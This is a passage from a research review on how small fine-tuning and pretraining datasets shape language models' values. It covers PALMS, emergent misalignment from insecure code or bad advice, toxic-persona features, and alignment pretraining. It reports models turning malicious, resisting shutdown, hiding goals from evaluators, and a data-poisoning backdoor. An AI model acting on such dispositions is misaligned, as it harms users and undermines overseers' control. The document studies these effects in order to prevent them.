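where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about 58%, whether the increase was from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this pattern, there is no number of examples that is simply enough.

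They then tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended, and asked questions that combined an event with another fact, such as who the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023 is. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37%. A copy that they had first fine-tuned on multistep reasoning went from 27% to 55%. So a small dataset can teach new facts, contrary to the strictest reading of the hypothesis, but how well a model uses them depends on its earlier training.

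Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ to score at least δ on T

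The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. The team used the model to compress the text, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 99% takes up 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 40% takes up 1.3. Examples close to what the model would have written therefore add very little to the program's length.

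By this measure, some skills take very little information to unlock. On their own, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school math. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly worked by prompting, with no training. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. But the smallest model kept improving until its program reached about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore accept the critics' evidence that more data keeps helping and still maintain that a short program unlocks most of the performance. Their program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

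They deliberately write of "adapting" models rather than aligning them, and none of their tasks measures values. If their account also applies to values, the amount of information needed to teach a value would depend on how well the base model already represents it. A moral outlook that is common in the pretraining data might take a few kilobytes, while a rare one could take far more.

### Eighty texts about values

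The most direct early test of values came two years before LIMA. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty and likability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words.

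Only ten of the 80 questions targeted subjects on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and included one on why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The researchers checked those answers against their own positions too. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the questions and answers came to about 120 kilobytes, against 570 gigabytes of pretraining data, which is about 0.00002%, or one part in five million. (OpenAI's own percentage is a hundred times smaller, apparently because it added a percent sign without multiplying the fraction by 100.) With two passes through the data and four examples per batch, training updated the largest model's parameters only 40 times.

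The researchers tested every model with five questions on each subject, collecting three answers per question. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. The average ratings for the largest model were as follows.

| Subject | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
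| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average score across subjects rose from 2.88 to 3.92, and the largest models improved the most. Scores on most tests of general ability changed by at most one percentage point. Solaiman and Dennison judged that 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, so the model was doing more than repeating answers. They suspected it was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired attitudes.

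The gains varied by topic, though. The largest was on human characteristics, and two of the five sensitive training questions that Solaiman and Dennison published are about what makes a person beautiful or likable. The smallest were on terrorism and sexual consent, which none of the five covers. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the fine-tuned model replied that it depends on whom you ask, which is very close to the training answer about beauty.

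Some of the improvement may also come from style. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the 80 answers. These copies scored between the original models and the values-trained ones on an automatic measure of toxic language, so good prose alone accounted for part of the change. But because the passages weren't answers to questions, the control can't separate the effect of learning a set of positions from that of learning to answer difficult questions calmly. Solaiman and Dennison suggested a better comparison, with control texts that expressed the opposite values.

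Their result gives no reason to think the method works better for good values than for bad ones. They wrote that GPT-3's pretraining data was so broad that this kind of fine-tuning could in theory support nearly any position. They took their own positions from a US perspective, and about three quarters of their raters were white. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomed the human involvement but stressed that the outcome depends heavily on the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

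PALMS shows that a tiny human-written dataset can shift a model's stated positions, including on questions not in the dataset. It tested models only on single questions in English, immediately after fine-tuning. It didn't test whether the shift would persist when users argued back, when the model had to act in a task, or after further training.

### Reasoning examples written by AI

In early 2025, researchers got similar results with small sets of reasoning examples, many of them written by AI. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions, mainly from mathematics websites, competitions and exams. They had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer to each, then selected 1,000 examples. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model had already been through post-training, so the thousand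 examples added to a great deal of earlier training.

Training on the thousand selected examples raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The trained model, s1, solved 17 when the researchers made it reason longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Training on the whole collection of 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the selected thousand, and training on a random thousand gave much worse results. A model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored well above s1, so fine-tuning could achieve more than it did with a thousand examples.

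An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than its results. The examples seem to have taught the model a style of long deliberation and frequent checking, which improved its skill by helping it make better use of the mathematics it already knew.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions. It scored 57.1% on problems from the same competition and 94.8% on a broader mathematics benchmark. An earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data scored 6.5% and 59.2%. They make the stronger claim that the number of examples needed depends less on how hard the task is than on how much relevant knowledge the model already has and how clearly the examples show that knowledge being used. That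 would explain why such small sets began to work for mathematics only after developers had added far more mathematics to pretraining.

In the more recent *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), minimal examples that showed a 1-billion-parameter base model only the form of an answer were enough to prepare it for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. This works in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, so training can correct what the examples got wrong. No such program exists for most questions of value, so mistakes in a small set of moral examples would be much more likely to stay in the model.

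### Does it matter who wrote the examples?

Examples that teach reasoning don't need to be written by humans. Muennighoff and colleagues later trained a better model by replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, a change also described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The share of answers that their grader judged correct also rose, to 63%. AI models did much of the selecting too. Two Qwen models attempted every question so that the team could discard the easy ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their attempts and sorted the questions by subject. Ye and colleagues likewise used AI models to find problems that were hard enough.

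LIMA's win over Alpaca doesn't by itself show that human writing makes better training data, because the two datasets also differed in size, variety and how carefully they were chosen. Jha and colleagues cite later work in which training on about 9,000 of Alpaca's examples matched training on the full set, which means much of the AI-written text was redundant. Human authorship also didn't guarantee good results in LIMA's own tests, where unfiltered Stack Exchange answers worked less well than filtered ones even though people had written both.

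Solaiman and Dennison had a similar experience with values. In their first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the training answers. The model's output was as weak as her answers, and they noticed that it also tended to be more biased, though they didn't investigate this. They got better results after hiring a professional writer. Both sets of answers came from people, so the difference must lie in how well the answers were written or in what they conveyed.

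These experiments suggest that, for teaching style and skill, how examples are chosen matters more than who wrote them. They don't show whether the same is true for values, because none of them had a person and an AI model answer the same moral questions from the same stated positions. Errors in the examples may also matter more for values, since training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

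Selection also requires a standard. In mathematics, the standard is a reference answer, which an AI model can easily apply. For PALMS, the standard was eight position statements that people wrote before any of the training texts existed. Even if an AI model had written all 80 answers, people would still have decided what counted as a good answer, as long as they wrote the statements and checked the answers against them.

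## Why can narrow examples change a model's whole character?

Solaiman and Dennison's 80 texts stated the positions they wanted the model to take. A fine-tuning set can also change a model's values without mentioning them. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This change directly involves values because it affects the model's recommendations and stated goals, although most of the tests measure answers to single questions rather than actions.

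### The insecure code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole the user didn't ask for, without warning them. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

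How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because the team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior.

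Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The second control contained the same insecure code as the original set, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in what an answer implies about the assistant, because adding vulnerable code to people's work without telling them requires bad intent and supplying it on request doesn't.

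This contrast doesn't hold in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran a larger replication with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and counted a model as misaligned only if its copy trained on insecure code did significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. When an opening asked what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, each with more than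 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

The saved checkpoints also suggest how many examples the change takes. In the affected runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came between steps 8 and 36, or after roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples at 128 per step. By then the models had learned, on average, 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code. In these runs the broad change came after the narrow skill, and stopping early could often prevent it.

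But insecure code seems to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI wrote sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets misaligned it more than training it on the code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly with a list that began with robbing a bank. The paper also cites earlier work in which models of only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found probably doesn't apply to bad advice.

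AI models wrote the answers in most of these datasets, but human writing can have the same effect, even when other people rated it highly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on two sets of answers that people had posted to an online chemistry forum, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and one with the lowest-voted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the low-voted answers caused more.

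### A persona from 208 bird names

Training data can have this kind of effect even when it is harmless and accurate. Betley and another group of colleagues took 208 now-obsolete bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short exchanges in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives one of these names. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that the model then took on a broad nineteenth-century persona on subjects unrelated to birds.

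The effect was much weaker in open models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones on 600 examples made from the same names, at most 10% of the answers sounded like the nineteenth century. Their test questions included some whose answers obviously depend on the speaker's era, such as how many states the US has and what recent advances there have been in military technology. An AI judge scored the answers generously. In a related set of runs, a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of the answers that the judge had marked as showing one.

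The result concerns an era, so it bears on values only by analogy, but it shows how little the examples need to have in common with the behavior they bring out. Other cases are easy to find. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every dataset raises the rate of some behavior, such as resisting shutdown, that a reader of the data would struggle to predict.

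### How a persona could spread a narrow lesson

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation that begins in pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to represent what kind of person is speaking. For example, once it has identified a speaker as a villain, it can predict that speaker's lines more easily. Pretraining therefore leaves the model with a set of personas (simulated characters with consistent traits), some of which are malicious or reckless.

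Fine-tuning on bad advice then reinforces any change that makes the bad advice more probable. The model could learn each wrong answer separately, or learn a rule that applies only to car maintenance. But it already has a reckless persona, and making that persona more active raises the probability of all 6,000 wrong answers together, so training strengthens it. Because the persona is also linked to views on crime, power and other people, the model's answers on those subjects change too, although no example mentioned them.

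The bird names show why a few examples could be enough. Suppose the odds are initially a million to one against the speaker being a nineteenth-century naturalist, and each outdated name is ten times as likely to come from the naturalist as from a modern assistant. Six names make the odds even, and a seventh makes the naturalist ten times as likely as the assistant. Training doesn't calculate these odds, and real examples aren't independent evidence. But training still moves the model toward the naturalist, because one change to the speaker's identity improves the prediction of every name.

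Some of the evidence fits this account well. Training on obviously wrong advice caused slightly less misalignment than training on subtly wrong advice, and produced more absurd or satirical answers. That makes sense if the model is inferring a speaker, since someone who says you should never see a doctor may well be joking. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the sum of the subjects' separate effects. This fits too, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sports and code is more likely to have a bad character than someone who is wrong only about medicine.

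The explanation also depends on the broad change being easier to learn than the narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that it is, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports the argument that the broad solution is also more stable and fits the training examples with less error. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on one set of bad financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found none that behaved meaningfully better.

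### Finding and steering the "toxic persona"

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues looked for the persona inside GPT-4o. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret individually, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

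x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how strongly its direction is present. The dictionary had about 2.1 million directions, called features, and for any one token nearly all the a's are zero. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesized that the important concepts form during pretraining.

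They then gave 44 test questions to GPT-4o and to its misaligned versions, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen after fine-tuning. A rise could be a mere side effect of misalignment, so they tested the top 1,000 by steering. This means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing:

x′ = x + s·d

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s suppresses it. The team kept the ten features that most influenced misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

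The strongest of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth in the original list. In pretraining text, it activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data, on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a persona. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o, without any bad fine-tuning, produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

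Later work on open models supports the same conclusion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering single features in aligned models. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf had a model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf then used the differences in the model's activations to locate a persona component before any bad fine-tuning. Removing this component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona component to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4%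 misaligned answers.

That is strong evidence that the effect depends on something already in the model, but it has two gaps. Removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the removal may have prevented the learning itself rather than just its spread to other behavior. Nadaf also tested only one model, which had already been through post-training, so we can't tell whether the component came from pretraining.

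### Does the whole character change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They gave misaligned models 822 questions from real chats and measured how far the original model's activations for each question were from its activations for the training data. The further a question was from the training data, the less malicious the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instructed a model to play an evil character.

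Rewriting bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. The test questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so advice-style training data resembles them more than code does. In one model, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a direction almost unrelated to the one strengthened by bad medical advice. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behavior worse.

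These results count against the idea that one evil persona takes over everywhere, but Wang and colleagues don't quite claim that. In their own tests, models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors. A model could have several bad characters and express each mainly in situations like those it was trained on. If so, "character" is a reasonable word for what changes, as long as it includes characters that appear only in some situations.

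Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning adds a bad persona or wears away the good one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) calls these amplification and erosion, and notes that they look the same from the outside. Schreiber and Goldstein lean toward erosion, because the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and so had less of a good persona to erode. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own answers instead of giving it bad ones to copy. Scores alone seem more likely to strengthen a character the model already has than to build a new one. Some of the models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

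### How much bad data does it take?

In the experiments described so far, every example was bad. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad, or 1,500 examples. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75%, or 4,500 examples, and was mild. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, or 300 examples, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

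Because the total stayed at 6,000, each additional bad example replaced a good one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share, and some of the poisoning studies have the same limitation. The good examples also covered the same subject as the bad ones, so the two sets competed directly.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, put the threshold much lower, concluding that performance and safety both fall dramatically when 10% of the data is wrong. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time. Their results don't support the safety claim. The table shows their results when the wrong data was financial advice with obvious errors. The middle columns count answers to about 100 finance questions, and the last column covers unrelated questions.

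| Share of wrong examples | Answers rated excellent | Answers rated dangerous | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 51 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 72 | 22.5% |

When 10% of the data is wrong, the number of excellent answers falls sharply, with most becoming merely good. It then barely changes until more than half of the data is wrong, which would be odd if the wrong data caused the drop. A likelier cause is fine-tuning itself, which may have replaced GPT-4o's polished answers with the plainer style of the training set. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared their models only with the original GPT-4o, not with a copy fine-tuned entirely on correct answers. In their code experiments, they found no malicious answers to unrelated questions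 at any share of wrong data.

Most of the gap between the 10% figure and the 25% and 75% figures arises because the first measures the quality of answers on the subject, while the others measure malice outside it. Some disagreement remains, since bad health advice misaligned Wang and colleagues' model at 25%, while bad financial advice had no such effect in the other study until 75%. The subject and the test may both matter. Ouyang and colleagues set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so a malicious answer with a 5% chance of appearing would never show up. Reported rates also depend on the model and the training setup, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, so there is no single safe percentage of bad data. When Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat instead of secure code, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions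 even when 90% of the data was insecure.

### Reversing the change

Reversing the misalignment took far less data than causing it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each (140 examples, though they report 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned.

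The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the bad character without removing the narrow habit that had brought it out. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. A model can also do well on standard questions without having fully recovered, because conditional misalignment, which shows only when a prompt resembles the bad training data, can survive 10,000 good examples.

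*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, and at first it recovered within 40 examples. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. They didn't test GPT-4o, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but a change in style can evidently be mistaken for a change in values here too.

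### Selecting a character

If the persona account is broadly right, these experiments show how many examples it takes to select a disposition the model already has, and we can infer little from them about how many it would take to create one. That would explain why 208 bird names can make a model respond as if it were in the nineteenth century, while Bordt and Pawelczyk needed millions of tokens to teach a few facts about a fictional government of Mars. The model had already read a great deal of nineteenth-century prose but nothing about that government.

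The quick reversal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that 120 good examples can outweigh 6,000 bad ones. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o extensively to have a helpful character, and the good examples only had to restore it. They might do much less for a model that had never had that character. The good examples also came after the bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done as 2% of a single mixture.

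Selection makes it both easier and riskier to anchor a model's values with a small human-written collection. The collection wouldn't have to spell out a complete morality, because examples of one kind of good conduct might select a character that is decent in other ways too. But every example, even one with no moral content, would also be evidence about the speaker. The chemistry answers suggest that sloppy technical writing could undermine a collection even if its ethical passages were excellent.

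Selection also depends on which characters pretraining provides. The villains that Vetter and colleagues traced came from stories on the web, and the patient, honest adviser presumably came from similar sources. If AI systems write most of the pretraining text for later models, they will influence which characters are available, and a small human collection may have fewer to select from.

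## Can a small AI-written share instill values?

Pretraining data includes descriptions of AI systems, often behaving badly, from science fiction, news reports and safety research. A model that is told it is an AI assistant may draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. Documents making up about 1% of the data changed how often the models chose to deceive people or seize power in imagined situations. This result bears directly on values, at least as far as a model's stated choices reveal them. But AI models wrote all of those documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small share of human writing would have the same effect.

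### One percent of documents about AI

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion more in midtraining. One version used an ordinary corpus, and another used a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. A third used the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving well. In a fourth, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly.

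To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one. The bad action would obviously appeal to an AI, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, the model is in charge of designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

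There were 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, and 1,503 textbook questions. For each question in the first group, six other AI models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents looked like research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts or film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, which the team held out to test whether what a model learned from the documents would carry over to other questions.

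The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The first two columns of figures are for base models, and the last two are for the same models after post-training.

| Training data | Base, matching questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Talk of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
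| Good documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good documents at the very end only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
| Bad documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad documents at the very end only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding good documents throughout training cut bad choices from 45% to 9%, a much bigger improvement than filtering achieved. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering left the model with no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. The good documents often described an AI that considered the bad action and decided against it. The improvement was just as large on the held-out questions, although the same model wrote these questions in the same format and about the same kinds of risk.

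The intervention was larger than the 1% figure suggests. The good documents numbered about 7.5 million, or 30,000 times the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The team's filter flagged 9.3% of the web corpus as related to AI, so the good documents made up roughly a tenth of the AI-related pretraining text. Their share of the text that was mainly about AI was probably higher, because the filter was deliberately broad and caught many pages that mentioned AI only in passing. Very few of the flagged pages can have described an AI weighing the choices in the test. The result therefore fits the idea that a source's influence depends on its share of the text on the same subject.

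The ordinary base model started out choosing the bad action 45% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the list. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to tell the two actions apart, rather than from a change in its preference between them. Guessing can't explain the 74% in the last row, though, so documents of this kind can evidently push a model in either direction.

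### The last 500 million tokens

In the runs where the documents came at the very end, the team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. The 500 million synthetic tokens made up about 0.09% of the model's total training data, yet they changed the base model more than when eleven times as much synthetic text was spread throughout training.

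Most of the apparent advantage of good documents over bad ones disappears when the documents are added late in training. In the runs that used them throughout, good documents seem much more powerful, because the bad ones raised bad choices by six points and had no effect on the held-out questions. But adding 500 million tokens at the end could have moved the base model's rate of bad choices to 1% with good documents or 74% with bad ones.

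This shows that recent text has a large effect, but not that a source with 0.09% of a single mixture can have one, because the late documents made up half of the text in their own stage. The team admits it doesn't understand all of these dynamics. The model trained on bad documents throughout pretraining became better behaved early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents had stayed the same. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

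### What survived post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference optimization on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good documents throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

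Post-training also undid some of the advantage of adding documents late. The model that had reached 1% went back up to 15%, slightly worse than the model trained on good documents throughout. Strangely, the model trained on bad documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, though adding bad documents late had no such benefit. The team tentatively suggests that a model that has learned clearly what bad behavior is can more easily be trained out of it.

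The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with users asking for something dangerous, and rarely covered an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. More relevant post-training might have helped the ordinary model catch up. The team also tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size from other developers. These models chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time, close to the 13% of the best model in the main experiment. With the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 did slightly better than that model, at 8%. Developers can apparently reach similar scores on this test in other ways.

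Tice and colleagues ran two further tests of how durable the good behavior was. In the first, they trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The scores stayed about the same as after post-training. This is encouraging, but nothing in the new data promoted bad behavior.

In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, to see whether documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining would prevent emergent misalignment. All four of the main models still became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining recipe consistently did better than the others. The model whose pretraining included millions of these documents, once fine-tuned on risky financial advice, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.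 So this small share improved the model's behavior before fine-tuning but didn't anchor its values against harmful fine-tuning.

### How narrow is the effect?

Some of the team's other results suggest that the models learned something fairly specific from the documents. On a standard personality test, the models hardly differed in traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The good documents reduced manipulative and callous answers in the base model, but post-training removed most of that difference.

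The team also tried adding stories to midtraining, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories came to 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million tokens of synthetic documents normally used at that stage, but worked much less well. This is possibly because most of the words in a novel describe plot and scenery, and perhaps also because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test.

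Two-option questions can't show what a model would do in a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addresses both gaps. OpenAI took a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens per set. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

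On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On seven tests of chat behavior, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same. The good documents helped in a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail someone, but the copy trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

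On the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as it did without any. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment may have made the issue more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved. If so, the documents had an effect, but not through the values they portrayed. The experiment used less synthetic text than the original and added it only in midtraining, so a larger amount might have had a stronger effect.

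### Three thousand documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested concern for animal welfare. Developers seldom train for this value, so it is easier to trace to the added data. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to generate about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents described this concern as natural for competent institutions and helpful AI systems, and as leading to better results, but contained no instructions to care about animals.

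The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on these documents and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then asked both copies 26 questions about situations that affect animals. An AI judge marked each answer on criteria such as whether it considered the animals' interests and whether it suggested less harmful alternatives. After that, they continued training both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

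| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents learned from 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the first row doesn't show that documents teach values better than dialogues. The other rows show that the advantage faded quickly, and after 5,000 examples the difference was no longer statistically significant. In its list of contributions, the paper describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning, but its results mostly contradict this.

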